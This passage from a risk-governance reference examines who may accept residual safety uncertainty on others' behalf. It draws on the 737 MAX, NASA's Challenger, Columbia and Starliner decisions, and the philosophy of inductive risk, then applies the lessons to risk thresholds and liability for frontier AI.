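- It assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly.

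Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describe this as a forecast of one fatal crash every two years. That is correct as an average, but it assumes the software stays unchanged for 30 years in a fleet of 4,800. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. In the risk form, reproduced in the committee's hearing record, the FAA judged the risk to the fleet low enough for flights to continue until then. It was accepting about seven months of risk with a much smaller fleet.

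A rough calculation suggests why that looked bearable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years (years of service by a single aircraft). Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019, and seven months of service by that many is about 226 aircraft-years. The chance of at least one crash in that time is about 2%, by the formula used earlier for the military fuel seal.

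Now change the assumption about pilots, and suppose that the crash rate rises in proportion to the number who fail.

| Pilots who fail to respond properly | Chance of at least one crash in seven months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% |
| 1 in 4 | 44% |

These figures are only illustrative, since the FAA's own method took more into account, but they show how heavily the decision depended on a number with little evidence behind it. Boeing's slow test pilot was one person in one simulator session, so that test alone could not supply the right figure, though it did give a reason to doubt 1 in 100. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the inspector general's third review also found that quantifiable data on human factors was lacking and that the FAA's guidance for assessing risk after an accident was about a decade old.

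Even a 2% chance of killing everyone on an airliner is high for an industry this safe. One could defend accepting it for a few months if grounding the fleet would have done great harm, or if the pilots had known exactly what to look for. But whoever made the decision needed to understand how uncertain the 2% was.

It is hard to say who that was. A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the analysis at three meetings, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. On 13 February 2019, the office's manager met the MAX's chief project engineer at Boeing to discuss and sign a schedule for the fix. The power to ground the aircraft belonged to the Administrator. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, agreed in an interview with committee staff that "we" had decided the changes could wait. He was not familiar with the details of the analysis, however, and the FAA refused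 to tell the committee who else had known about it.

In the British armed forces, a risk of so many deaths in one event should go to the head of the service, who would make sure the minister knew. The FAA had an analysis, a board and a signed schedule, but no comparable record that its head had seen the forecast and chosen to accept the risk.

After the first crash, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other authorities had already done so. The inspector general found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled any internal recommendation to act sooner. Continued flight was therefore the default while the evidence was incomplete.

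### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers today

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over the crashes, and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical systems. It also approves each member of a delegated unit, and company managers who interfere with the members' work can face penalties.

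The duty to disclose would clearly have covered MCAS, whatever Boeing called it, and the requirement to check assumptions directly addresses the assumed four-second response. That requirement still depends on the quality of the check. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure while the FAA was testing the revised MAX. The FAA had delegated no part of that review, so ending delegation was not enough to make the evidence independent.

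Boeing kept its delegated unit after the crashes, but the unit lost some of its powers. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorisation for three years. From 29 September that year, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weekly, under an arrangement the FAA (2025) announced.

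Boeing and the FAA were inspecting the same production lines, so their findings could usefully be compared. Over eight months, they reported similar findings, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk (2026), *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*). Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also covered only whether Boeing had built each aircraft properly, so it would not have detected a design fault such as the faulty version of MCAS in the 737 MAX of 2018.

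The FAA has kept more of the work for new designs. When it approved the 737-7 on 3 August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew warnings (FAA, 2026). It has also certified the larger 737-10, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*.

### Risks that airlines accept

A type certificate does not establish that a particular airline can operate the aircraft safely. American airlines, like British train operators, must have a safety management system. They must also specify which levels of management may accept a risk. Each airline's accountable executive controls its money and staff and has final responsibility for safety. Since 2024, the same regulations have also covered other organizations, including the largest manufacturers.

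An airline might, for example, decide whether its crews have enough experience to fly into a difficult airport at night. The accountable executive can pay for more training or cancel the route. The executive's role is similar to that of a British duty holder, except that the executive runs a business and may answer to shareholders.

The executive of an airline flying the MAX could not have meaningfully accepted the uncertainty about MCAS, because Boeing had not told its customers about the software. Airlines relied instead on the FAA's certificate. Companies with several kinds of approval may now use one safety management system under a single accountable executive, according to NATA's *Flight Standards Service and Aircraft Certification Acknowledgement* (2026). That could help a company that both builds and operates aircraft, but it would not give an airline access to a manufacturer's test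 results.

According to the Senate committee, the FAA also repeatedly allowed Southwest Airlines to operate dozens of aircraft whose airworthiness was unknown, over several years. The airline and the regulator both left this assurance deficit open, and passengers had no way of knowing about it.

### The FAA's own risk policy

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) sets common steps for FAA officials who assess and accept risk, and distinguishes the agency's role as a service provider from its role as a regulator. When the FAA runs air traffic control, it controls the risk directly and can stop an operation. When it regulates a manufacturer or an airline, the company owns the operation and is responsible for managing its risks.

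That division is sensible for day-to-day operations but leaves responsibility unclear in design approval. The manufacturer owns the risk, but the FAA has found the design safe enough, sometimes through the manufacturer's own employees. Each can say the other was responsible, as the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case could.

The policy recognises that the FAA may be unable to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, for instance because it lacks the legal power or no affordable solution exists. Officials must then record their analysis, decision and reasons, use whatever controls they have, and keep monitoring the risk. Issues that affect the wider aviation system go into a shared tracking tool. But each of the FAA's main branches may use its own assessment method for issues that affect only that branch. Aircraft certification and airline oversight both belong to the Aviation Safety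 branch, so officials could presumably still handle a problem like MCAS without using the agency's common risk grid.

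## What happens when the reviewer and the decision-maker disagree?

The effect of an objection depends heavily on the power the rules give it. Thirteen engineers objected to the rudder cable of the 737 MAX, and an FAA manager approved it anyway. In American defence, one user representative can invalidate the acceptance of a serious risk by withholding agreement. NASA divides the decision among three parties. The loss of two space shuttles led to that arrangement, and Boeing's Starliner capsule tested it in 2024.

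### Five degrees of power

The weakest reviewers can only give advice, which the decision-maker may ignore. Ignoring it is riskier if the decision-maker has to answer in writing, because an investigator may read the answer after an accident. The American user representative has a stronger power, required concurrence, which means the decision-maker needs the representative's agreement. A right of escalation lets the reviewer take the dispute to somebody senior to the decision-maker. A veto stops the activity, and nobody in the organisation that wants to proceed can overturn it.

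| Power | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Advice that may be ignored | Nuclear peer reviewers; FAA specialists, whose managers can overrule them |
| Advice that needs a written answer | Rail assessors; specialist advisers to British defence projects; nuclear safety committees, on significant matters |
| Required concurrence | User representatives in American defence, for serious and high risks; NASA's technical authorities |
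| Escalation | NASA's technical authorities, if they and the manager cannot agree; to some extent nuclear safety committees, because ONR learns when management rejects their significant advice |
| Veto | ONR, where an activity needs its permission; the FAA, which can withhold a certificate; Britain's rail regulator, but only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk |

The order is only approximate. Escalation achieves little if the senior person wants to proceed as much as the manager does. Who bears the burden of proof can also matter more than the reviewer's formal power. When evidence is missing, Britain's rail regulator may be less able to stop a project than an adviser whose question the project must answer before it continues.

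### Three parties to one decision

NASA's risk management directive, NPR 8000.4, is now in its revision C. It requires formal processes for accepting risk that are "clear, transparent, and definitive". When a decision would leave a risk to human safety, three things have to happen:

- The responsible programme, project or operations manager formally accepts the risk.
- The relevant technical authority formally concurs, judging the case on its technical merits.
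- The people who would be in danger formally consent, or an official spokesperson and their chain of supervisors consent for them.

NASA's technical authorities are senior specialists in engineering, safety or medicine. They report through their own chain, so programme managers do not control their careers or budgets. If a manager and an authority disagree, they take the dispute up both chains together, with a final appeal to the Administrator, who heads the agency. NASA's project rules let a manager proceed "at risk" during an appeal. That is reasonable for a disputed design choice, which engineers can reverse, but a launch is irreversible, so the authority must concur before it happens.

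This arrangement separates decisions that the York guidance on software left to experts and unspecified managers. The manager owns the risk and wants the benefit. The technical authority judges the evidence and has no launch date to meet. The crew can refuse the risk, which gives them far more say than the people at RAF Kinloss had over the Nimrod.

### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work.

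Thiokol's engineers had little evidence for their argument against launching. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had shown the worst leakage past the seals, but the seals had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the argument, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

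Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, later told the presidential commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. The company was used to showing NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that they would fail, and it could not. There was too little data about cold seals to prove either claim, so the decision depended largely on the assumption about who had to prove what.

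A NASA manager had said during the discussion that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto. Its engineers could only advise, and the managers who could have used the veto were anxious to satisfy a major customer. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' objection.

NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the accident, but much the same thing happened in January 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing from military cameras or satellites. Shuttle managers did not pursue them, partly because nobody could show that the damage was serious enough to need them, although the images might have shown this. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

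The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had again been left to prove that a situation was unsafe. It called for an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The board's proposal would have given an independent authority sole control over waivers, so that authority would have decided which departures from the requirements to accept. NASA's technical authorities today are independent, as the board wanted, but they agree or disagree with a decision that the programme manager makes.

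### What nobody knew about Starliner

In 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to each build a spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX first flew a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024, for a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days.

As the capsule approached the station, five of its thrusters (small engines for steering) failed, and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them and docked. According to NASA's investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. Before the first of those flights, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they had been qualified for.

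The investigators found that NASA had accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and had mischaracterised its severity. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, added that earlier inquiries had sometimes accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". An unexplained fault is an assurance deficit, and this one had persisted through two test flights.

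The mischaracterisation would have undermined all three parts of NASA's arrangement. If the technical authorities concurred and the crew consented based on that analysis, they agreed to a smaller risk than the real one, and more approvals based on the same analysis would not have corrected the error.

By August, engineers had a plausible mechanism from ground tests, in which a Teflon part swelled as a thruster heated up and blocked the flow of propellant. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* reports that they still could not say how much firing would cause the blockage. The thrusters had to hold the capsule steady while larger engines slowed it for re-entry, so a loss of thrust then could have been fatal. "We just don't know how much we can use the thrusters", said Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations.

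### The decision to bring it back empty

Boeing declared its confidence in the spacecraft on 2 August. Opinion inside NASA was divided, or at least unsettled. Russ DeLoach, the agency's chief of safety, said in mid-August that most people thought they needed more data to make a good decision. Officials also said that nobody could formally dissent yet because there was no agreed plan.

That explanation points to a weakness in required concurrence. A reviewer can't withhold concurrence until a manager proposes something definite. Starliner's managers and engineers argued for weeks over what to propose, and during that time anyone who doubted the capsule could only try to persuade the others.

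On 24 August, NASA's leaders decided to send Starliner home without the astronauts. Officials called the decision unanimous and said the discussions had been tense but not heated. But in 66 later interviews with NASA's investigators, people described yelling, and one compared opposing the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The same reversal of the burden of proof had preceded the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and NASA's safety chief had been consciously trying to prevent it.

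*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports remarks by Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander who sits on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress. He said managers could start by looking for a way to make Starliner safe for the return, or they could start by treating it as "no-go for return" and plan on another vehicle until somebody showed that the failures would not recur. The second approach would have been better, because missing evidence would then count against going ahead. It also requires another vehicle, which NASA had in SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

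Starliner landed safely on 7 September, but one thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent. NASA officials said at the time that a redundant thruster had taken over and that astronauts would have been safe on board. The investigators agreed that one thruster had remained for that direction of movement, but pointed out that losing it too would have killed a crew. The 24 August decision was right given what the people deciding knew then. The safe landing is little evidence either way, since they could not have known how close the margin would be.

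### What the investigation found

NASA published the Starliner investigation on 19 February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes Challenger and Columbia. Nobody was injured on the Starliner flight, but the category also covers any loss of controlled flight and any mishap that costs $2 million or more. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times that threshold.

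The investigators named three root causes. Boeing's engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the programme and never learned enough about the spacecraft to accept it properly. NASA also wanted two working providers so much that it tolerated more risk to keep Boeing in the programme.

The hands-off approach matters most for the power of reviewers. NASA had bought a transport service at a fixed price, and Isaacman said this had left it without the knowledge to certify the vehicle confidently. A technical authority can be fully independent of the programme and still have little basis for a judgement if the evidence belongs to a contractor. The safety panel's annual report for 2025, as SpaceQ summarises it, recommended that NASA's contracts give it enough technical insight to manage the risks it is responsible for.

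It was also unclear who was deciding. NASA did not declare a mishap while Starliner was in orbit. Doing so would have prompted an investigation led by its safety office. Gizmodo reports that Precourt told reporters this contributed to a long period in which "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear". Roulette quotes an official who told the investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA's rules let its own people take a disagreement as high as the Administrator, but many of these arguments were between NASA and Boeing. Others never became formal disputes. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* notes that people had questions dismissed as "too detailed" or "out of scope", with no procedure to ensure that somebody dealt with them.

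The same safety panel had been less critical a year earlier, when its report on 2024 commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. Both assessments can be fair, because NASA reached a good decision through a bad process, and people outside the meetings could at first see only the decision.

A week after publishing the investigation, Isaacman replaced the heads of space operations and of the commercial crew programme. NASA's announcement did not mention Starliner, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* notes. NASA and Boeing now hope to fly the capsule with cargo in late December 2026 or January 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, NASA Eye Starliner Uncrewed Return To Flight In December* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after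 an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not board it until 2028.

### What a veto costs

Requiring several people to agree stops more bad decisions, but also more good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that managers propose 1,000 flights, of which 50 are unsafe. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of stopping an unsafe flight and a 10% chance of stopping a safe one.

| Who must agree | Unsafe flights that go ahead | Safe flights stopped |
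|---|---|---|
| One person | 25 | 95 |
| Three people who judge independently | About 6 | About 257 |
| Three people who rely on one briefing and always reach the same verdict | 25 | 95 |

If all three people judge independently, the two extra people prevent about 19 unsafe flights and block about 162 safe ones. That is probably worthwhile if an unsafe flight kills its crew and a blocked one is only delayed by a month. It looks worse if the blocked flight was carrying a rescue party. If all three rely on the same briefing, the extra signatures achieve nothing, and they may do harm if each signatory trusts the others to check, as happened with the Nimrod.

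A person with a veto will be blamed for an accident but seldom for a flight that never happened. Other people bear the consequences of a refusal. When NASA brought Starliner back empty, two astronauts lost their seats on the next SpaceX mission so that Wilmore and Williams could use them, and a trip planned for eight days lasted until March 2025. Avoiding the risk clearly justified those consequences. But a reviewer who never has to consider such consequences can go on refusing long after the evidence is good enough, and the benefit is lost without anyone in particular having decided to give it up.

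That benefit can be hard to weigh, as NASA's wish for a second provider shows. NASA concluded that this wish had distorted decisions about Starliner. Schedule pressure made things worse, because for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the launch was supposed to be less than six months away. Yet having another provider also allowed NASA to refuse to put its astronauts back in Starliner, and someone who looked only at the spacecraft's thrusters would have missed this reason for wanting two providers.

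When the reviewer can only advise, one person weighs the danger against the benefit and answers for the result. That person can also overrule every expert, as Thiokol's managers did when they recommended launching Challenger. A duty to reply to the experts in writing would have made the overruling harder to hide, but the managers might well have written the reply and still recommended launch.

NASA aims to keep a single owner while giving the reviewer enough power to stop a flight. The manager answers for both the benefit and the risk, the technical authority can refuse, and a deadlock goes to the Administrator, who is responsible for both safety and the programme. This is a better design than a veto alone or advice alone, but it needs a definite proposal, honest evidence and a senior person who gets involved in time. Bill Nelson, the Administrator in 2024, announced the decision to bring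 Starliner back without its crew. Isaacman complained that nobody at that level had stepped in during the teams' dispute to refocus them on the mission and the crew.

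## What entitles anyone to accept uncertainty on other people's behalf?

NASA's rules require the people in danger to consent before a risky flight. Nobody asks people who live near a reactor or board a new type of airliner for similar consent, so somebody else accepts the remaining uncertainty for them. Technical skill alone does not entitle anyone to do this, because deciding that the evidence is good enough also means deciding how much it would matter to be wrong, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

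### From evidence to values

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgements in order to do science at all. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. It applies directly to a safety claim, such as the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack:

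1. Somebody has to accept or reject the claim, because the system either goes into use or does not.
2. No amount of evidence makes the claim certain.
3. Whoever accepts it must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which means applying a threshold, even if nobody writes one down.
4. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so accepting the claim involves a value judgement.

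Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A manufacturer should demand much more confidence in the drug than in the buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

The fourth step is easier to see with numbers. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner, Jeffrey (1956) imagines someone who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should go, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 is positive. If falling in would be ten times as bad as skating is good, the sum becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, which is negative, and the skater should stay at home.

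In general, going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from being right and *L* is the loss from being wrong. The limit is 50% if they are equal, about 9% if the loss is ten times the gain, and about 0.1% if it is a thousand times the gain. Drilling more holes in the ice would improve the estimate of 80%, but it would not help anyone choose among those limits. A lone skater can choose the limit by personal taste, but a teacher who sends a class onto the ice is choosing it for the children.

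Rudner's argument shows that accepting a claim involves values. The further conclusion that technical skill cannot authorise the acceptance depends on assuming that engineers know no better than other people how much a stranger's death matters. That assumption seems right, although an engineer who has investigated fatal accidents may have thought about it harder than most. Rudner himself wanted scientists to keep making these judgements, but to make them consciously and precisely.

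Regulators have a lot of room for value judgments when they set risk limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A chance of one in a million a year is acceptable under the British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while one in a billion is unacceptable under the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but it is hard to think of a purely technical reason for a gap of more than a thousandfold.

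A company can make the same kind of choice without anyone noticing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system with a risk score of 0.18 counts as acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. Checking the score against the threshold is easier than deciding what the threshold should be, which the organisation had already done when it approved 0.25.

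### Can experts just report the probability?

Jeffrey thought that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. A scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it is for a child or a pet monkey, and the same evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. The scientist should therefore report how likely the vaccine is to be safe and leave the decision to the doctor or the vet. The York guidance on software divides the work similarly, with experts judging the evidence and managers deciding what to do.

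Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and that this acceptance also needs a threshold. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the difficulties with his own view "may be fatal".

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replies more practically that experts take risks on other people's behalf long before they report anything. Researchers who test whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. In any given experiment, a stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. The researchers must also decide which data are sound and how to interpret them. An official who receives only the final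 result cannot weigh those choices, and may not know that anyone made them.

For many assurance deficits, there is also no agreed probability to report. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 70%. They thought such high confidence would be very hard to reach where a component depended on a forecast. An argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that some harmful events from frontier AI cannot yet be given probabilities, and that nobody has even imagined some of the others.

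Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful. An expert can report a range, list the tests nobody ran, and explain which choices could have changed the result. But a manager who hears that the chance of a fault is "somewhere between 1% and 30%" must decide how cautious to be, which is another value judgement.

*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, favoured the people at risk by default when the science was uncertain. Inspectors were to apply the precautionary principle if there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit calculation to rule out a safety measure confidently.

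### Tolerability and consent

HSE treats tolerability as a social judgement. Its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with to secure some benefit, trusting that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Some people may still object. An engineer who has estimated how likely a chemical works is to kill its neighbours therefore cannot work out from calculations about the works whether society is willing to live with that risk.

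The same document suggests an upper limit on the annual chance of death of about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public.

The usual justification for this difference is consent. A worker at the chemical works earns a wage, receives safety training and can resign. A neighbour may get nothing from the works and may have lived there before it was built. But a worker's consent is often imperfect, because people need wages and employers do not always tell them about the dangers. Airline passengers fall between the two. They choose to fly, but those on the 737 MAX could not have consented to the risk from MCAS, because even their pilots had not heard of it.

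Consent does not excuse an employer from reducing the risk. In guidance that has since been withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to consider workers and the public separately but to apply the same ALARP approach to both. In HSE's example of a conflict between the two groups' interests, storing a dangerous chemical in drums instead of a large tank makes the neighbours safer but endangers the workers who change the drums. HSE expected the company to weigh the added danger to its workers against the benefit to the neighbours.

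The operator of a power station cannot ask every neighbour for permission, and one refusal among a million people would block the project. Governments therefore decide for them. Under the same guidance, companies had to weigh the danger to the individuals most at risk and the chance of many deaths at once. They could usually leave out wider public concerns, because HSE had dealt with those when it developed the rules. The British armed forces tell ministers about politically sensitive risks, and the 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review called for the government to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. Elections are a crude way to authorise such decisions, since people cannot vote on individual engineering decisions. But they can at least vote out a government, and a company's neighbours have no such power over its managers.

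Frontier AI makes representation harder because no national government can claim to act for everyone exposed. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies provide their services globally, so the harm could occur anywhere.

### Five tests

These arguments, and the accidents and near misses in other industries, suggest five tests for anyone who might accept a residual assurance deficit on other people's behalf. The five tests are this reference's own synthesis, and no law or standard lists them together.

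| Test | Question | A case in which the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the holder understand the gap? | The Nimrod project team rated a fire hazard "Tolerable" without a proper assessment |
| Control | Can the holder change or stop the system? | The assessor on the Cambrian lines closed a serious finding but had no power over the software or the trains |
| Accountability | Does the holder answer for a wrong decision? | The FAA kept no clear record of who chose to let the 737 MAX fly on after the first crash |
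| Independence | Is the holder free of gain from approval? | Railtrack accepted the safety cases of the train companies that paid it |
| Mandate | Have those exposed authorised the holder, directly or through government? | Nobody at RAF Kinloss had a say in the Nimrod safety case |

For the knowledge test, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a statement defending the claim that they understand enough to decide. They would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and do the same for the system and the decision. They would also list what they do not understand and whether it matters. That list may be the most useful part, because nobody can knowingly accept a gap they cannot identify. The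 researchers devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone. They worry that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent but that no human understands.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. The power to warn or publish a report is not enough. The paper also calls for evidence that somebody has used the power to stop a system, or has tested that power in front of independent observers. If a decision is irreversible, whoever holds control must be able to prevent it. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall the copies.

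Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate answerability from accountability. An official who has to explain a decision is answerable, but is accountable only if the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by how the official handled the evidence and warnings available at the time, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly could still be defended.

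The independence test covers bribes and bonuses, but also other interests that can depend on approval. These include the value of a manager's shares, a launch date the manager has promised, the manager's next promotion, and a consultant's next contract.

Some of these tests conflict. The people who understand a gap best usually work for the company that made the system, as Boeing's engineers did. An outsider can learn from them by working alongside them for years, but may come to share their outlook or hope for a job at the company. Control can also undermine independence, because a regulator that orders detailed changes to a design will later have to judge its own work.

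Accountability can bias a decision toward refusal, the opposite of the bias that profit creates. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. An official with a veto may pass the independence test because they gain nothing from approval, but still have a personal reason to refuse.

A minister may have a mandate from millions of voters but know very little about software. Secrecy also makes the mandate test harder to meet, because people cannot authorise a gap they have never heard of, and publishing the details of a weakness in an AI system's safeguards could help attackers. In practice, the public would probably have to authorise a type of decision in advance, through a law that names who decides and sets the limits.

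One response is to have different people apply different tests, as NASA does with its technical authorities, managers and astronauts. This can work if it is clear who has to decide, which was unclear on the Nimrod.

### When nobody could pay for the damage

Courts can order a chemical works to compensate neighbours who never agreed to its presence. Compensation is a poor substitute for consent, but it gives the company a reason to be careful. If the damage far exceeds what the company could pay, the neighbours won't be fully compensated, and the threat of liability won't make the company careful enough.

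*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power because harm from either could exceed the whole industry's ability to compensate. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain but, as the paper notes, does not limit the harm an accident could do.

Suppose an AI company is worth £500 billion and expects to earn £10 billion from releasing a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £50 billion, five times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only £0.5 billion, and the release looks well worth it to the company. (These figures are invented, and they leave out any benefit to users beyond what they pay, which could be large.) Executives can make this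 mistake without being callous if they count only the company's own gains and losses.

A standard business technique has the same flaw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes "risk bearing capacity", which is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This is a sensible limit for an investment but a bad one for a catastrophe, because a company that would go bankrupt from £500 billion of damage has nothing more to lose if the damage reaches £50 trillion.

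Accountability after the event is much weaker for catastrophes. British military duty holders may have to defend their decisions in court after an accident, but a court might be unable to do anything useful after a large enough one. Penalties would have to apply earlier and whether or not harm followed, for instance to an executive who released a model without recording a known assurance gap. A mandate also matters more when the people exposed to the risk can expect neither a say in the decision nor compensation.

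Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for harm that is more serious or harder to reverse. They cite a Dutch nuclear limit that becomes a hundred times stricter whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. The limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in a billion a year for one that kills 1,000. For a million deaths, which is well beyond the rule's intended use, the limit would be one in a million billion a year. As with the strictest railway targets, no test could confirm that a system met it, so a great deal would depend on who had accepted the gaps in the safety argument.

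Rudner raised a similar case in 1953. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they had settled on that level of confidence, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Most of the people they might have killed did not know the project existed.

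### Who should set the limits for AI?

There are two main ways to set a limit for a frontier AI model. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be, for example by specifying how much a model may increase the chance of a costly cyberattack. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine decisions. They suggest relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them.

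They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company, and regulators have better incentives to protect them. They want companies to set explicit thresholds until regulators do. In 2024 they observed that companies already made these choices implicitly whenever they developed or deployed a model. A threshold set in advance would at least stop a company from deciding what risk was acceptable after seeing its results.

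Companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, which is one argument for leaving the matter to them. But governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. Neither side has all the relevant information, which is a reason to share it, but companies' knowledge does not give them a better claim to decide how much danger strangers should face.

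The company would still have influence under a public limit, because it would estimate whether its own model met the limit and would have a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors judge different steps of an attack. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack, and another how much it helps them obtain the material. That would make it harder for any one assessor to push the total towards a convenient answer.

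Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds and apply them differently. Developers also often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin is meant to cover tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that fail. A developer that leaves it out is in effect accepting an assurance deficit without recording the decision.

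They also found no settled way to combine different risks into a judgement about a whole model. A developer could accept the cyber risk, the biological risk and several others separately without anyone accepting their combined risk.

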